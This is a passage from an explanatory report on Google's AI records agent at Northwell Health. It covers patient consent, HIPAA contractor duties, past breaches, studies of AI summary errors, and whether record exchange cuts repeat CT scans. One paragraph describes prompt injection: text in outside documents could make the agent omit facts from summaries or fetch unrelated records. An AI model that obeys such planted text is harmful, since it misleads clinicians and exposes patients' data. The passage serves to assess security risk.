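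These accounts are consistent if the outside records are ones the customer has already received. When Northwell's Epic software retrieves a document from the hospital near the woman's relatives, the document becomes available inside Northwell, and an agent with the right connector could perhaps read it there. Neither Google nor Northwell has published anything showing that the agent itself searches hospitals across the country. The permissions also suggest that it doesn't, because a Northwell doctor has no account at the other hospital and therefore no permissions there for the agent to inherit. For the same reason, HCA Healthcare and Northwell do not gain access to each other's charts by both becoming Google customers.

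If this reading is right, Google's agent would not have found D'Angelo's four earlier CT scans. Epic, TEFCA or Healthix would have to find them, and the agent could then point them out to the doctor. That could still be valuable, because records from other hospitals tend to arrive as long, repetitive documents that a busy doctor may not open. But the project's success would then depend heavily on exchange networks that Google does not run and that Northwell could use without Google. Northwell could settle this by saying whether the agent can read outside documents that Epic has retrieved but nobody has yet added to the patient's chart.

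A connector to claims would not fill the gap either, because Northwell's billing system has only the bills that Northwell sent. Highmark Health owns an insurer, so it might be able to learn from that insurer's claims that a patient had a scan elsewhere, if its privacy rules allow it. Northwell would need the woman's insurer to share its claims.

### Consent in New York

HIPAA allows a hospital to send records to another provider for treatment without asking the patient. New York also gives patients some choice over who can view their records in the state network. According to a training guide from Healthix (2021), member organizations did not need consent to contribute data, but might need it to view data from elsewhere. The other hospital's report could therefore be in Healthix without the Northwell doctor being allowed to open it.

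Another training guide, from Healthix (2021), sets out what the doctor could see after each choice:

- If she has given Northwell consent, authorized staff can see all her data.
- If she has never filled in a form, they can see it only in an emergency, and only once.
- If she has refused Northwell, they can see only Northwell's own data, even in an emergency.
- If she has refused every organization, none of them can view her information through Healthix.

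A patient who can talk can give or refuse permission at the registration desk. Healthix's *Authorization for Access to Patient Information* (2021), a state form for emergency services, lets the patient choose whether a named provider can see records from the different places where they have had care. If the woman is unconscious and has never filled in a form, the doctor can use emergency access, which hospitals call "breaking the glass". Hixny (2026) tells patients that it documents every use of emergency access and starts an audit to check that staff followed the procedure.

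New York has since changed the rules that govern the network. Regulations in force since July 10, 2024 require the state health department to set up a process for recommending network policy, with patients taking part, according to New York eHealth Collaborative's *Statewide Collaboration Process* (2025). Some details of the 2021 guides may be out of date, but patients still have the choice. Hixny still described emergency access in June 2026, and Healthix (2026) updated the form patients use to deny all Healthix members access to their records that same month.

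A patient's refusal in Healthix may not stop the same report from reaching Northwell through Epic's exchange or TEFCA. Neither uses Healthix's forms, so the outcome depends on the two hospitals' policies and on other privacy laws, such as the federal rules that give extra protection to records from addiction treatment programs. Because the agent combines everything it can read, Northwell will have to make sure the summaries leave out anything the patient asked Northwell not to use.

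A doctor who uses emergency access, known as breaking the glass, declares that there is an emergency and answers for that decision afterwards. If the agent prepares charts in the background for everyone in the waiting room, no doctor has made that declaration. The cautious approach would be to leave emergency access to the doctor and let the agent read only what the doctor has opened.

### Google's duties as a contractor

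Under HIPAA, a company that handles patient records on a hospital's behalf is a business associate, and the two must sign a contract that limits what the company can do with the records. Google would have to protect the data, report breaches to Northwell and hold its own subcontractors to the same terms. Federal regulators can also penalize a business associate directly.

Healthix has a similar requirement. Its June 2024 privacy policy (Healthix, 2024) allows a member to use an outside company for treatment, care management or quality improvement, with a business associate contract where HIPAA requires one. That passage doesn't mention appealing insurers' denials. Northwell would therefore have to check that the network's rules allowed it to use Healthix records for appeals, even if the agent could already read the same records for an emergency doctor.

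Constantin reported that Google says it never uses customer data to train its foundation models, the general models behind products such as Gemini. This addresses one of the worries patients are most likely to have, but not how long Google keeps doctors' questions and the answers they get, or who at Google can see them. Customers can also choose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and if Northwell used those, it would need to know what those companies may do with the data. The answers should be in Northwell's contract with Google, which is not public.

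The agent also brings a security risk that older record software did not have. A document from outside could contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Because the agent is read-only, such text could not make it change a chart, but it might make it omit information from a summary or fetch records unrelated to the task.

### Earlier disputes and breaches

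Google's previous hospital projects have led to several disputes. Ascension, a hospital system, gave Google identifiable patient records without telling the patients, in a project that became public in 2019. Both organizations said this complied with HIPAA because Google was acting as Ascension's contractor. The federal health department opened an inquiry but has not announced a penalty.

Also in 2019, a patient sued Google and the University of Chicago, whose hospital had given Google patient records for research. The records had no names but included dates and doctors' notes, and the patient argued that Google could combine these with its other data to identify people. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023, ruling that the patient could not sue because the complaint did not claim that Google had tried to identify anyone.

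The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detected kidney injury. Britain's data protection regulator found in 2017 that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not told patients enough. A claim for damages on behalf of the patients failed in 2023 and again on appeal in 2024. The courts in both countries ruled on whether the patients had a valid claim, so Google's victories are weak evidence that patients would approve of such projects. The cases do suggest that Northwell should tell its patients about the agent before they learn of it from the press.

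In spring 2023, hackers stole Northwell patients' data from a contractor, Perry Johnson & Associates, which typed up doctors' dictated notes. The breach affected about 9 million people across several health systems, including about 3.9 million Northwell patients. The stolen data included diagnoses and, for some patients, Social Security numbers. Patients sued, and in 2024 a federal panel combined the cases in a New York court. Under HIPAA, the company was a business associate of Northwell, as Google is when it handles patient records for Northwell. Google has far greater security resources than a transcription company, but the breach shows that one contractor's failure can affect millions of patients.

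In an older case, a thief stole a laptop in 2012 from the car of an employee at Northwell's research arm, the Feinstein Institute for Medical Research. The laptop held data on about 13,000 patients and research participants. The institute agreed in 2016 to pay $3.9 million to settle with federal regulators, who had found that it lacked adequate rules on who could see such data and on taking laptops off the premises.

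## Summarizing the records and checking the summary

By now the Northwell doctor may have the family doctor's notes on the woman with abdominal pain, last month's CT report, and perhaps a 60-page file from the hospital near her relatives, much of it copied from one day's note into the next. Google's agent can reduce all this to a short summary. The summary helps the doctor only if it leaves out nothing important and takes less time to check than the file takes to read.

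### How the agent writes a summary

The doctor opens the woman's chart and asks for her history. The agent takes much of its plan for answering from a skill, a set of expert-written instructions for one kind of task. Constantin reported that the product has five ready-made skills, and Pennic lists one that compiles a patient's history and another that prepares for an appointment. According to HelenTech, the history skill separates current problems from resolved ones, lists allergies, and points out conflicting information about medicines. The appointment skill covers recent events, current medicines, and unfinished tests and consent forms.

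Hospitals can also write their own skills. Northwell could write one for abdominal pain in the emergency room that always looks for earlier abdominal scans and the latest kidney test.

Next, the agent fetches records through its connectors. Google has not published how the agent searches them, but Gao, Balu and colleagues describe a similar tool at Duke University's health system in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Scout's main AI model splits the request into searches, sends helper agents to find laboratory results, medicines and passages in notes, and collects the results before it writes anything. A document that the search misses can't appear in the summary, however good the model is. At Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, researchers gave GPT-4.1 tools to search the hospital's records. They reported in *EHR-MCP* (2025) that the model was nearly perfect at simple retrieval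 but had trouble with complex tasks.

A model then writes the summary. Constantin reported that simple administrative tasks go to fast, cheap models and complex clinical work to stronger ones. Summarizing a long patient history presumably counts as complex, but Google has not said how it separates the two. Two Northwell doctors who make similar requests might therefore get summaries from different models, with different error rates.

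The model drafts the summary and attaches a source to each finding. In Scout, a citation opens the exact passage the model used. It isn't clear whether Google's citations are as precise, and a link to the start of a 60-page file would help little in an emergency room.

Finally, the agent flags gaps and conflicts between records, Gioino reports. These might include a follow-up test that nobody did or two medicine lists with different doses. Google has not explained how the agent chooses between conflicting records. The safest design would show both records with their dates and let the doctor decide.

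Because the agent is read-only, a mistake in a summary cannot alter the woman's allergy list or order a scan unless a person acts on it. This is a real safeguard, but doctors copy text, and a false sentence pasted into a note becomes part of the chart. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), which describes an evaluation by staff at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, warns that small inaccuracies can build up when summaries feed later documents. Read-only access also limits the time saved, since the doctor still has to write the note, update the list of problems and enter the orders.

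### Two kidney tests that disagree

For many CT scans, staff inject a contrast dye that makes organs and blood vessels easier to see. The dye can harm kidneys that are already working badly, so doctors look for a recent kidney test, whose result is reported as an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). Healthy young adults have an eGFR of around 100. American radiologists and kidney specialists advise precautions, such as intravenous fluids, when it is below 30.

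In this invented case, the woman's Northwell chart has an eGFR of 82 from March 12, 2026, and doesn't list any kidney disease. The outside hospital's file has an eGFR of 28 from October 14, 2026, when she was badly dehydrated. Neither chart has a later result. A good summary would contain something like this:

> The records conflict on kidney function. A Northwell family practice recorded an eGFR of 82 on March 12, 2026. An outside hospital laboratory reported an eGFR of 28 on October 14, 2026, when the patient was dehydrated. No later result was found.

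Both numbers may be correct. Kidneys often recover after dehydration, so hers may have recovered by now, and a quick blood test would show whether they have. The summary is useful if it leads the doctor to order that test before deciding on the dye. The table shows three ways the summary could go wrong.

| Error | Text in the summary | What the doctor finds on opening the citation |
|---|---|---|
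| Omission | "Kidney function normal: eGFR 82 on March 12, 2026" | The March result, exactly as quoted |
| Invented statement | "A kidney specialist advised against contrast dye" | A document that contains no such advice |
| Wrong date | "eGFR 28 on October 14, 2025, recovering to 82 by March 2026" | A result dated October 14, 2026 |

The wrong date is off by only one digit, but it makes a recent decline look like an old problem that got better. A doctor who opened the citations would catch both the wrong date and the invented advice. The omission is harder to catch, because the March result is genuine and checking it would only reassure the doctor.

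### What studies of real charts have found

Northwell sites that have switched to Epic could also use Epic's own summary tool. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested that tool at UC San Diego Health with six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians. In their comments on 147 summaries of recent patients' charts, the physicians reported missing information 46 times and false information 5 times. One summary left out that a patient was a candidate for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had used. Another gave the wrong severity for a narrowed heart valve.

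Those comments cover only the errors the doctors noticed, so the true numbers are probably higher. But the software was already old when the doctors tested it in 2024. It used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only about 6,000 words at a time, including its answer. The doctors complained about this limit 27 times. Current models can take in far more text.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) found many more false statements when it systematically compared AI summaries of 100 emergency visits with the doctors' original notes. For GPT-4, 47% of the summaries left out something clinically relevant and 42% contained an unsupported statement. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but an omission that is harmless for most patients, such as a missing kidney test, is dangerous for a few.

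Omissions have persisted in newer models, including one of Google's. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize a hospital stay for each of 25 patients at a large academic medical center. They had trained software on thousands of older summaries by doctors to predict which sentences in a chart a doctor would think worth including. The software listed ten such sentences that seemed to be missing from each Gemini summary, and two experienced clinicians judged them independently. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 as meaningful omissions, or 5.6 per summary. Both confirmed 71, or 2.8 per summary, and 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both confirmed.

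These numbers could be too high, because the reviewers saw a short AI-written explanation beside each sentence, and the researchers included no decoys to test whether the reviewers were agreeing too readily. They could also be too low, because nobody searched the charts for omissions beyond the ten candidates. About half of the confirmed omissions were supported by only one clinician each, so part of the problem is that doctors disagree about what belongs in a summary.

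The best figures for unsupported statements in everyday use come from Stanford. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) studied ChatEHR, a tool Stanford built so clinicians could ask questions about a patient's chart. From 719 summaries from late 2025, they estimated an average of 0.73 statements per summary with no basis in the chart and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had no more than one error of either kind. In an earlier sample, common errors involved the order of events and the values of test results, which a doctor would need to sort out the two kidney tests.

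Stanford used an AI model to count these errors, and such counts can be too high. Gao and colleagues used a similar method at Duke, then checked the results by hand for five patients. The AI judge had flagged 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but 11 of the 17 were in the chart. Two more were true but lacked a proper citation. The remaining four, about 2% of all the claims, were real errors, and some of them came from relying on an old record that a newer one contradicted. If 11 of every 17 flags at Stanford were also wrong, its summaries would average about 0.8 unsupported statements instead of 2.3. Five patients are too few to rely on that correction, but it shows how much the count depends on whether an AI or a person checks the claims.

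Error rates are lower when an AI drafts a single note instead of summarizing a whole chart. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. The clinicians judged 44% of the invented content serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, which is more worrying than the result for emergency visits.

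### Comparing the agent with a doctor

Doctors also omit information from records and include fabricated statements. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records written by physicians and by AI for hospital patients with poisoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions per record, compared with 0.68 for physicians. Physicians wrote slightly more fabricated statements, 0.28 per record compared with 0.24 for GPT-5.1, but that difference could be due to chance. This evidence suggests that omissions are a bigger risk than fabrications when hospitals use AI to write records.

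How well a doctor does with the tool matters more for Northwell, and Duke has tested this in a randomized trial. Twenty clinicians and other staff in seven specialties each worked through ten patients' charts, five with Scout and five without. The tasks were realistic, such as filling in a form for a meeting about a cancer patient. Senior physicians scored the results without knowing which work had been done with Scout. On a scale of 0 to 10, the work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness and about the same for accuracy and relevance.

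Scout made the work more complete, even though tools of its kind are known for omissions. People searching a long chart by hand also miss things, and Scout's users had a specific task and could add whatever it left out. The Gemini summaries in the Stanford study were general accounts that nobody corrected. Northwell's doctors would probably do better to ask whether the woman has had an abdominal CT in the past year, and what it showed, than to ask for her whole history.

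The San Diego results also suggest that specific requests work better. Epic's tool used the same instructions for every doctor, and Kahl and colleagues thought this had probably caused some of the omissions, since emergency and primary care physicians look for different things. A Northwell skill written by emergency physicians could avoid part of that problem.

Some evidence also directly supports D'Angelo's view that outside records matter. More than half of ChatEHR sessions used records from other organizations. One Stanford user described a lymph node biopsy that nearly 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify. ChatEHR found an earlier cancer diagnosis from outside Stanford, which led specialists to a definite answer. A doctor who treated that patient as new would have missed the earlier diagnosis, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

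No published study appears to have tested Gemini for healthcare. The *OmitEHR* study used a 2025 Google model, but with the researchers' own instructions and none of Google's skills. Hackensack Meridian has published usage counts for its summary agent but no error rates. The counts are also uncertain, because Healthcare Dive put the number of clinicians at more than 1,200, not 7,000.

### Whether doctors open the citations

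Nobody seems to have published how often doctors open the citations in AI summaries. Duke told its trial participants to verify their work but did not report how many citations they opened. Stanford's training video sensibly stressed checking answers before acting on them, but that is little evidence of whether tired doctors do so at the end of a shift.

Checking every finding would use up the time the summary is meant to save. If a summary has 30 findings and each source takes 10 seconds to open and read, the doctor would spend five minutes checking. Doctors now spend only a little over five minutes reviewing a patient's chart, according to an analysis of 100 million visits that Kahl and colleagues cite. A sensible doctor will therefore check only the few findings that could change the next decision, such as the kidney test before a scan with contrast dye.

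Users rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout than without it, although the blinded reviewers found no drop in quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of a result when they have not found the information themselves. That doubt is useful if it makes them check, but it will probably fade after a few hundred good summaries. A hospital that measures checking only in the first month may therefore overestimate how much its doctors will keep checking. Northwell could log which citations its doctors open and compare the first month with the sixth.

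Citations cannot reveal what a summary leaves out, so a hospital needs another safeguard against omissions. The *OmitEHR* software listed likely omissions in under 20 seconds, for 3 to 13 cents per summary. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check that shows clinicians important sentences a summary has probably missed and lets a hospital set a limit on the average share of omissions that go unflagged. Reading a few extra sentences takes a doctor time, but much less than rereading the chart.

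### The 20 minutes and the 28 hours

D'Angelo gave no source for his claim that doctors spend 20 minutes on the computer for every 10 with a patient, but two observational studies support it. Sinsky and colleagues (2016) followed 57 physicians in four specialties, who spent 49% of the office day on records and desk work and 27% with patients, or about 18 minutes for every 10. Hill, Sears and Melanson (2013) observed emergency physicians at a community hospital, who spent 44% of their time entering data, 12% reviewing results and records, and 28% with patients. The first two add up to twice the time with patients, the same ratio D'Angelo gave. Both studies predate AI note-taking tools, so the balance may have improved since.

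A read-only summary can reduce only the time spent reviewing records. In the emergency study, reviewing took 12 of every 56 minutes at the computer, which would be about 4 of D'Angelo's 20 minutes. The share is larger in outpatient clinics. In Overhage and McCallie's (2020) study of EHR usage logs, the source of the 100 million visits, physicians used the record for about 16 minutes per visit and spent a third of that time reviewing the chart. At that share, reviewing would take between 6 and 7 of D'Angelo's 20 minutes.

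Duke's trial gives the best estimate of how much of this time an AI tool could save. Scout cut the average time for a task by 38%, from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, including the wait for the software's answer. VentureBeat reported that, according to Stanford's chief information officer, emergency physicians there spent 40% less time reviewing charts at handoffs in an early pilot. The report gave no details of how Stanford measured this. A 38% cut in the 4 to 7 minutes of reviewing would save roughly 1.5 to 2.5 of D'Angelo's 20 minutes.

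That saving is useful over a full shift, but it is far less than the full 20 minutes. It is also extrapolated from tasks that involved writing as well as reading. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of published research, found that most estimates of time saved came from controlled tasks and that checking the output could take back some of that time. Gao and colleagues think their result may be too low, because the tasks people brought to Scout in daily work were often longer and more tedious than those in the trial.

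For the doctor in D'Angelo's story, the summary could even add time. A doctor who treats a patient as new spends no time on outside records, so reading a summary of them adds a minute or two to the visit. The patient may get much better care as a result, but the hospital should not count the summary as saving time.

Google's figure of nearly 28 hours a week is weaker evidence because it comes from a survey, and people are poor at estimating how they spend their working week. It is believable as an estimate of all documentation and administrative work. Arndt and colleagues (2017) used EHR logs to study family physicians in Wisconsin and found that a full-time doctor spent 5.9 hours per weekday in the record, or about 30 hours a week. That time included writing notes, entering orders, answering messages and reviewing charts.

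Stanford's estimate of ChatEHR's value shows how easily such estimates can be inflated. Shah and colleagues assumed that each question saved 10 minutes of searching, or 50 hours a day for 100 users asking three questions each. Duke measured a saving of less than 4 minutes per task, which would reduce Stanford's total to about 18 hours.

### How a hospital should test the summaries

Northwell should test the agent on its own charts before doctors rely on it. Northwell cannot judge from results at Duke or Stanford how well the agent works with its own mix of old and new record systems. For a few weeks, it could have the agent prepare summaries without showing them to the treating doctors, and have other clinicians review a sample.

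A random sample shows how often errors occur in ordinary use. If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a sample that size would contain none about 5% of the time at that rate. If Northwell produced 1,000 summaries a day, a 1% rate would mean ten serious errors daily, so 300 is a reasonable minimum. Northwell should also review a separate group of difficult charts, such as those with long outside files, conflicting test results or records from a former Nuvance hospital. It should report the two groups separately, because combining them would overstate the error rate in ordinary use.

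The reviewers should not know whether a summary came from the agent or a clinician. Duke removed names, put every document into the same format and shuffled the order, which is a good model. Reviewers need to read the chart before the summary. Otherwise they will check the statements in front of them and overlook what is missing. Two reviewers should grade each summary independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

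The grades should reflect possible harm, because a simple count treats a misspelled drug name and a missing allergy as equals. A hospital could use a scale like this one, with separate totals for omissions and unsupported statements:

| Grade | Meaning | Example for the woman with abdominal pain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect on care | An old foot problem among her current conditions |
| 2 | Needs correcting, but her care would be the same | An eGFR of 82 copied as 85 |
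| 3 | Could change a test or treatment | Invented advice against contrast dye |
| 4 | Could cause serious harm | No mention of the eGFR of 28 before a scan with dye |

After release, Northwell would have to repeat the test whenever Google changed a model or Northwell changed a skill or a connector. For its automated tasks, Stanford keeps sets of charts with clinician-approved answers and reruns them whenever a model changes. It also periodically fetches some records again to catch retrieval failures. Northwell could do both, but only if Google tells it about model changes in advance. The contract should require this notice, because the product can send similar requests to different models.

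User ratings are a poor way to check summaries. Duke's users rated only about 4% of their interactions, and in San Diego some physicians gave summaries a positive rating but described problems with them in written comments. An AI judge can screen many more summaries, provided people check what it flags. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* also recommends watching for differences between groups of patients. One San Diego physician suspected sex bias after a summary left out a premenstrual disorder for which the patient had changed medicines.

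*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes organizing these checks by capability, such as summarization, instead of by product. This would suit Northwell, which could have Epic's and Google's tools summarizing the same patients' records. The same reviewers could grade both tools on the same scale, and Northwell would learn which one to keep.

Northwell also needs a rule for when to suspend a skill. If even one grade 4 error reaches a patient, it should suspend the skill involved until someone finds the cause. For less serious problems, the rule can be statistical. Suppose Northwell accepts a 1% rate of grade 3 and 4 errors and reviews 200 random summaries a month. It would expect about two such errors and could suspend the skill if it finds six or more. If the true rate were 1%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 2% of months. If the rate had risen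 to 5%, Northwell would suspend the skill within a month about 94% of the time. Northwell should settle these numbers before release, because the agent will be much harder to turn off once hundreds of doctors depend on it.

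## Deciding whether to repeat a scan

Even if the search and the summary work, and the Northwell doctor learns that the woman with abdominal pain had a CT scan at another hospital a month ago, the doctor still has to decide whether to order another. D'Angelo's argument holds only if knowing about an earlier scan often changes that decision. Researchers have tested this in several states and countries, with conflicting results.

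### Why doctors repeat scans

Doctors have at least five reasons for repeating a scan:

- They don't know about the earlier one.
- They have the radiologist's report but not the pictures.
- The pictures are too poor to use, or don't show the right part of the body.
- The patient's condition has changed.
- They are afraid of missing something.

Better record sharing can help doctors find scans they didn't know about or get missing images, but it can't fix blurred or outdated images and may do little to reassure a worried doctor.

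Most of the research on these reasons covers injured patients who had a scan at a smaller hospital before going to a trauma center. The trauma center's doctors nearly always know about the earlier scan, so these studies show how often doctors repeat scans they know about, but not how often they repeat a scan because they didn't know about the earlier one, which is D'Angelo's complaint.

*Computed Tomography in Trauma Patients Accepted in Transfer* (Vernon, Helmer and colleagues, 2019) reports why doctors at a trauma center in Wichita, Kansas, repeated scans in 2009 and 2010. About 95% of the 169 patients arrived with a disc containing all their scans, but doctors scanned 47% of those patients again. In the first five months, the most common reasons were poor image quality (47% of cases) and a possible missed diagnosis (36%). In 15% of cases, the attending doctor refused to read another hospital's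 scan.

The Wichita hospital then installed better viewing software and trained its staff. Complaints about quality fell to 14% of cases, but doctors still rescanned half of the patients, compared with 46% before. They more often cited an injury that had progressed or a need for additional views. The second group had only 26 patients, so the comparison is weak, but it suggests that a hospital can remove one reason for a repeat scan without preventing it.

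The reasons for repeating a scan vary a good deal from place to place. *Repeated computed tomographic scans in transferred trauma patients* (Jones, Woldemikael and colleagues, 2012) covered 211 patients in West Virginia and excluded repeats that doctors had ordered for clinical reasons. Of the remaining 149 repeat scans, 33% followed trouble opening or handling the images, and 25% followed problems with the report, which was missing or contradicted what the trauma staff saw in the images. *Repeated CT Scans in Trauma Transfers* (Hinzpeter, Sprengel and Alkadhi, 2016) reported that doctors in Zurich rescanned 74 of 85 transferred patients. It attributed 39% of these cases to failed transfer of the image data and none to poor image quality. In Queensland, Australia, the most common reason was a change in the patient's clinical situation, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Unnecessary repeat CT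 scans add radiation, cost*.

An agent that reads text could have supplied some of the missing reports in West Virginia, but it would have helped very little in Zurich, where the problem was with the images.

### Early studies of record exchange

The most encouraging result for D'Angelo comes from *Does Health Information Exchange Reduce Redundant Imaging?*, in which Lammers and colleagues studied emergency departments in California and Florida using patient data from 2007 to 2010. They counted a repeat when a patient had the same kind of scan, of the same part of the body, at an unaffiliated emergency department within 30 days. When the first visit included a CT, it was repeated in 14.7% of cases. The researchers compared 37 departments that joined a health information exchange with 410 that did not, and found that joining was associated with a fall of 8.7 percentage points in repeat CTs.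 The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 2.7 to 14.7 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Vest, Kaushal and colleagues (2014), in *Health Information Exchange and the Frequency of Repeat Medical Imaging*, combined insurance claims for 196,314 adults around Rochester, New York, in 2009 and 2010 with logs that recorded whether anyone had looked up a patient in the exchange. Doctors repeated 5.2% of scans within 90 days when someone had looked up the patient after the first scan, and 8.0% when nobody had. After they adjusted for age, illness, insurance and visits, the odds of a repeat were 25% lower with a lookup (95% confidence interval, 13% to 35%).

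That result came from ultrasounds and X-rays. For CT, the scan in D'Angelo's example, Vest and colleagues found no association. Their data included only about 350 repeat CTs, too few to rule out a useful effect.

Everson and colleagues studied how quickly doctors got outside records for 2,163 patients who came to the emergency department of a large academic medical center in 2014 and 2015. The doctors had requested and viewed outside records for every patient, some through Epic's exchange and others by fax or as scanned paper. *The Effects of Health Information Technology on Quality of Care*, a systematic review, reports that doctors got to the records about 58 minutes sooner with the exchange. For every hour sooner, a patient was 2.5 percentage points less likely to have a CT, and the visit was 53 minutes shorter. The researchers found no direct link between the exchange and the number of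 scans, so any benefit came through speed.

### Newer studies that found no effect

*Electronic connectivity between hospital pairs* (Adler-Milstein, Linden and colleagues, 2023) uses national Medicare claims from 2018 to examine 58,105 pairs of visits. In each pair, a patient over 65 had a CT or MRI during an emergency visit and made another visit within 30 days. The table shows how often doctors repeated a scan of the same body part using the same method, after adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals.

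| Where the patient went the second time | Patients with a repeat scan |
|---|---|
| A different organization with no shared exchange network | 31.9% |
| A different organization on a shared network | 29.6% |
| The same organization | 25.6% |

The 2.3-point gap between connected and unconnected hospitals could easily be due to chance. But one alternative analysis found a statistically significant reduction of 3.8 points, so the study doesn't rule out a small benefit.

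*Impact of Electronic Information Exchange on Repeat Imaging During 30-Day Readmissions* (2024) also used Medicare data from 2018, covering 275,860 hospital stays that were each followed by a readmission. Among patients without Alzheimer's disease, those readmitted to a different hospital had higher odds of repeat imaging than those who returned to the same one. The odds were 6% higher if the two hospitals shared an exchange and 5% higher if at least one belonged to no exchange, so sharing made no visible difference. But the study counted a chest CT after a chest X-ray as a repeat, which many doctors would consider a sensible next step.

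Record sharing has improved since these researchers collected their data. In 2009, Rochester's doctors had to open a separate web portal to see outside records. *Influences on Emergency Clinician Use of Health Information Exchange* (Dixon, Ghimire and colleagues, 2025) cites federal figures showing that 61% of US hospitals were searching for outside records through an exchange by 2021. In 2018, TEFCA was not operating and Northwell had not yet chosen Epic. A study with 2026 data might therefore find a larger effect. But sharing also improved greatly between 2009 and 2018, and the later studies still found a smaller effect than the earlier ones.

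### Why the results conflict

Hospitals that join an exchange differ from those that don't. Lammers and colleagues partly accounted for this by comparing each emergency department with its own past, which removes constant differences such as location. But a hospital may also buy new software or tighten its rules on scans in the year it joins, and their estimate of the exchange's effect would include the effects of those changes. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because most examined a few mature networks that doctors used more.

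Patients whose records doctors look up also differ from other patients. In Rochester, they were older and sicker and made more visits. The odds of a repeat scan were 44% lower with a lookup before adjusting for such differences, and 25% lower after. Differences that the researchers could not measure might shrink the gap further.

The Rochester study also has a timing problem. Vest and colleagues counted lookups only until the repeat scan or the 90th day, whichever came first. A patient rescanned on day 10 had 10 days in which someone might look up the record, while a patient with no repeat scan had 90. Lookups would therefore be associated with fewer repeat scans even if they had no effect. Adjusting for the number of visits in that period probably removes some but not all of this bias.

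Everson and colleagues may have reversed cause and effect in some cases. Staff take a very sick patient to the scanner at once, and the doctor might open the old records only afterward. The scan then caused the delay in reading the records, and faster access to them would not have prevented the scan.

The national studies have the opposite weakness: they measured whether two hospitals were connected, not whether anyone used the connection. In Rochester, someone opened the exchange after only 11.8% of scans. If lookups happened in 12% of cases and prevented a quarter of the repeats in those cases, an exchange would prevent about 3% of all repeats. That would lower the repeat rate at the unconnected hospitals in the Medicare study by about 1 percentage point, which Adler-Milstein and colleagues could hardly have distinguished from chance. Lookups may therefore help even though connecting hospitals,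 by itself, makes little measurable difference.

### Sharing the pictures

The evidence for sharing images is somewhat better. In July 2013, Arkansas set up a shared store for trauma patients' scans, and a trauma center in Springfield, Missouri, connected to it. *Impact of duplicate CT scan rate after implementation of transfer image repository* (Sheppard, Groll and colleagues, 2018) compared patients arriving from Arkansas with those arriving from Missouri, which had no such store. The share of Arkansas patients who had a duplicate CT fell from 11.5% to 9.0% over two years, while the share of Missouri patients rose from 16.3% to 17.8%.

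This comparison is useful because one hospital treated both groups, so a general change in its habits should have affected both. But it covers 194 duplicate cases at one hospital over three years, and the Arkansas rate was already lower before the store opened. In Ontario, Welk, Liu and colleagues (2016) found that a region with shared images had a 13% lower rate of repeat cross-sectional scans than its comparison area.

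These results are a reason for Northwell to invest in image sharing alongside the agent, which does not appear to fetch pictures itself.

### Whether a summary would remove the last obstacle

If doctors ignore outside records because finding and reading them takes too long, an automatic summary could succeed where exchanges have disappointed. Indiana's experience supports this. Its exchange dates from the late 1990s and covers more than 100 hospitals with emergency departments. When Dixon and colleagues selected emergency clinicians to interview, they counted anyone who logged in about once a week or more as a high user. All 21 interviewees valued the exchange. They said that one-click access to patients' records from their own software helped, but that poor usability and limited training held them back.

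An exercise in El Paso, Texas, also suggests that doctors would use the information if they were shown it. Noriega, Nañez and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Previous Emergency Department Visit Information on Care of Current Patients*, chose 55 patients who had visited two hospitals' emergency departments within three days. For each patient, two trainee emergency doctors read the chart of the second visit and then spent up to four minutes on the records of the first. For 56% of patients, both doctors said the earlier records would change whether they requested additional imaging. For 29%, both thought the doctor who treated the patient had not had those records. An unprompted summary would be most useful for these patients.

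The exercise probably overstates the effect on scans because the trainees had no patients waiting and were predicting their own behavior. The phrase "change whether they requested" also covers ordering a scan they would otherwise have skipped.

A summary may not prevent many repeat scans. In Wichita, nearly every patient came with the scans themselves, which are more useful than any summary, and doctors still rescanned almost half. Some emergency doctors will distrust another hospital's radiologist, and a summary of that radiologist's report won't reassure them. More text can also take up doctors' time. Mehmet Ayvaci, who co-wrote a study of health information exchanges and the length of emergency visits, said in Relias Media's *Investigators Find Connection Between Health Information Exchange Use, Shorter ED Stays* that information overload can make clinicians spend even more time at the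 computer, although exchanges shortened emergency visits on average.

Saving reading time alone would not prevent many scans. Duke's tool saved less than four minutes per task. If each hour saved lowers the chance of a CT by 2.5 percentage points, as Everson and colleagues estimated, four minutes would lower it by less than 0.2 points. A summary would have to prevent scans mainly by informing doctors who would not otherwise have opened the records.

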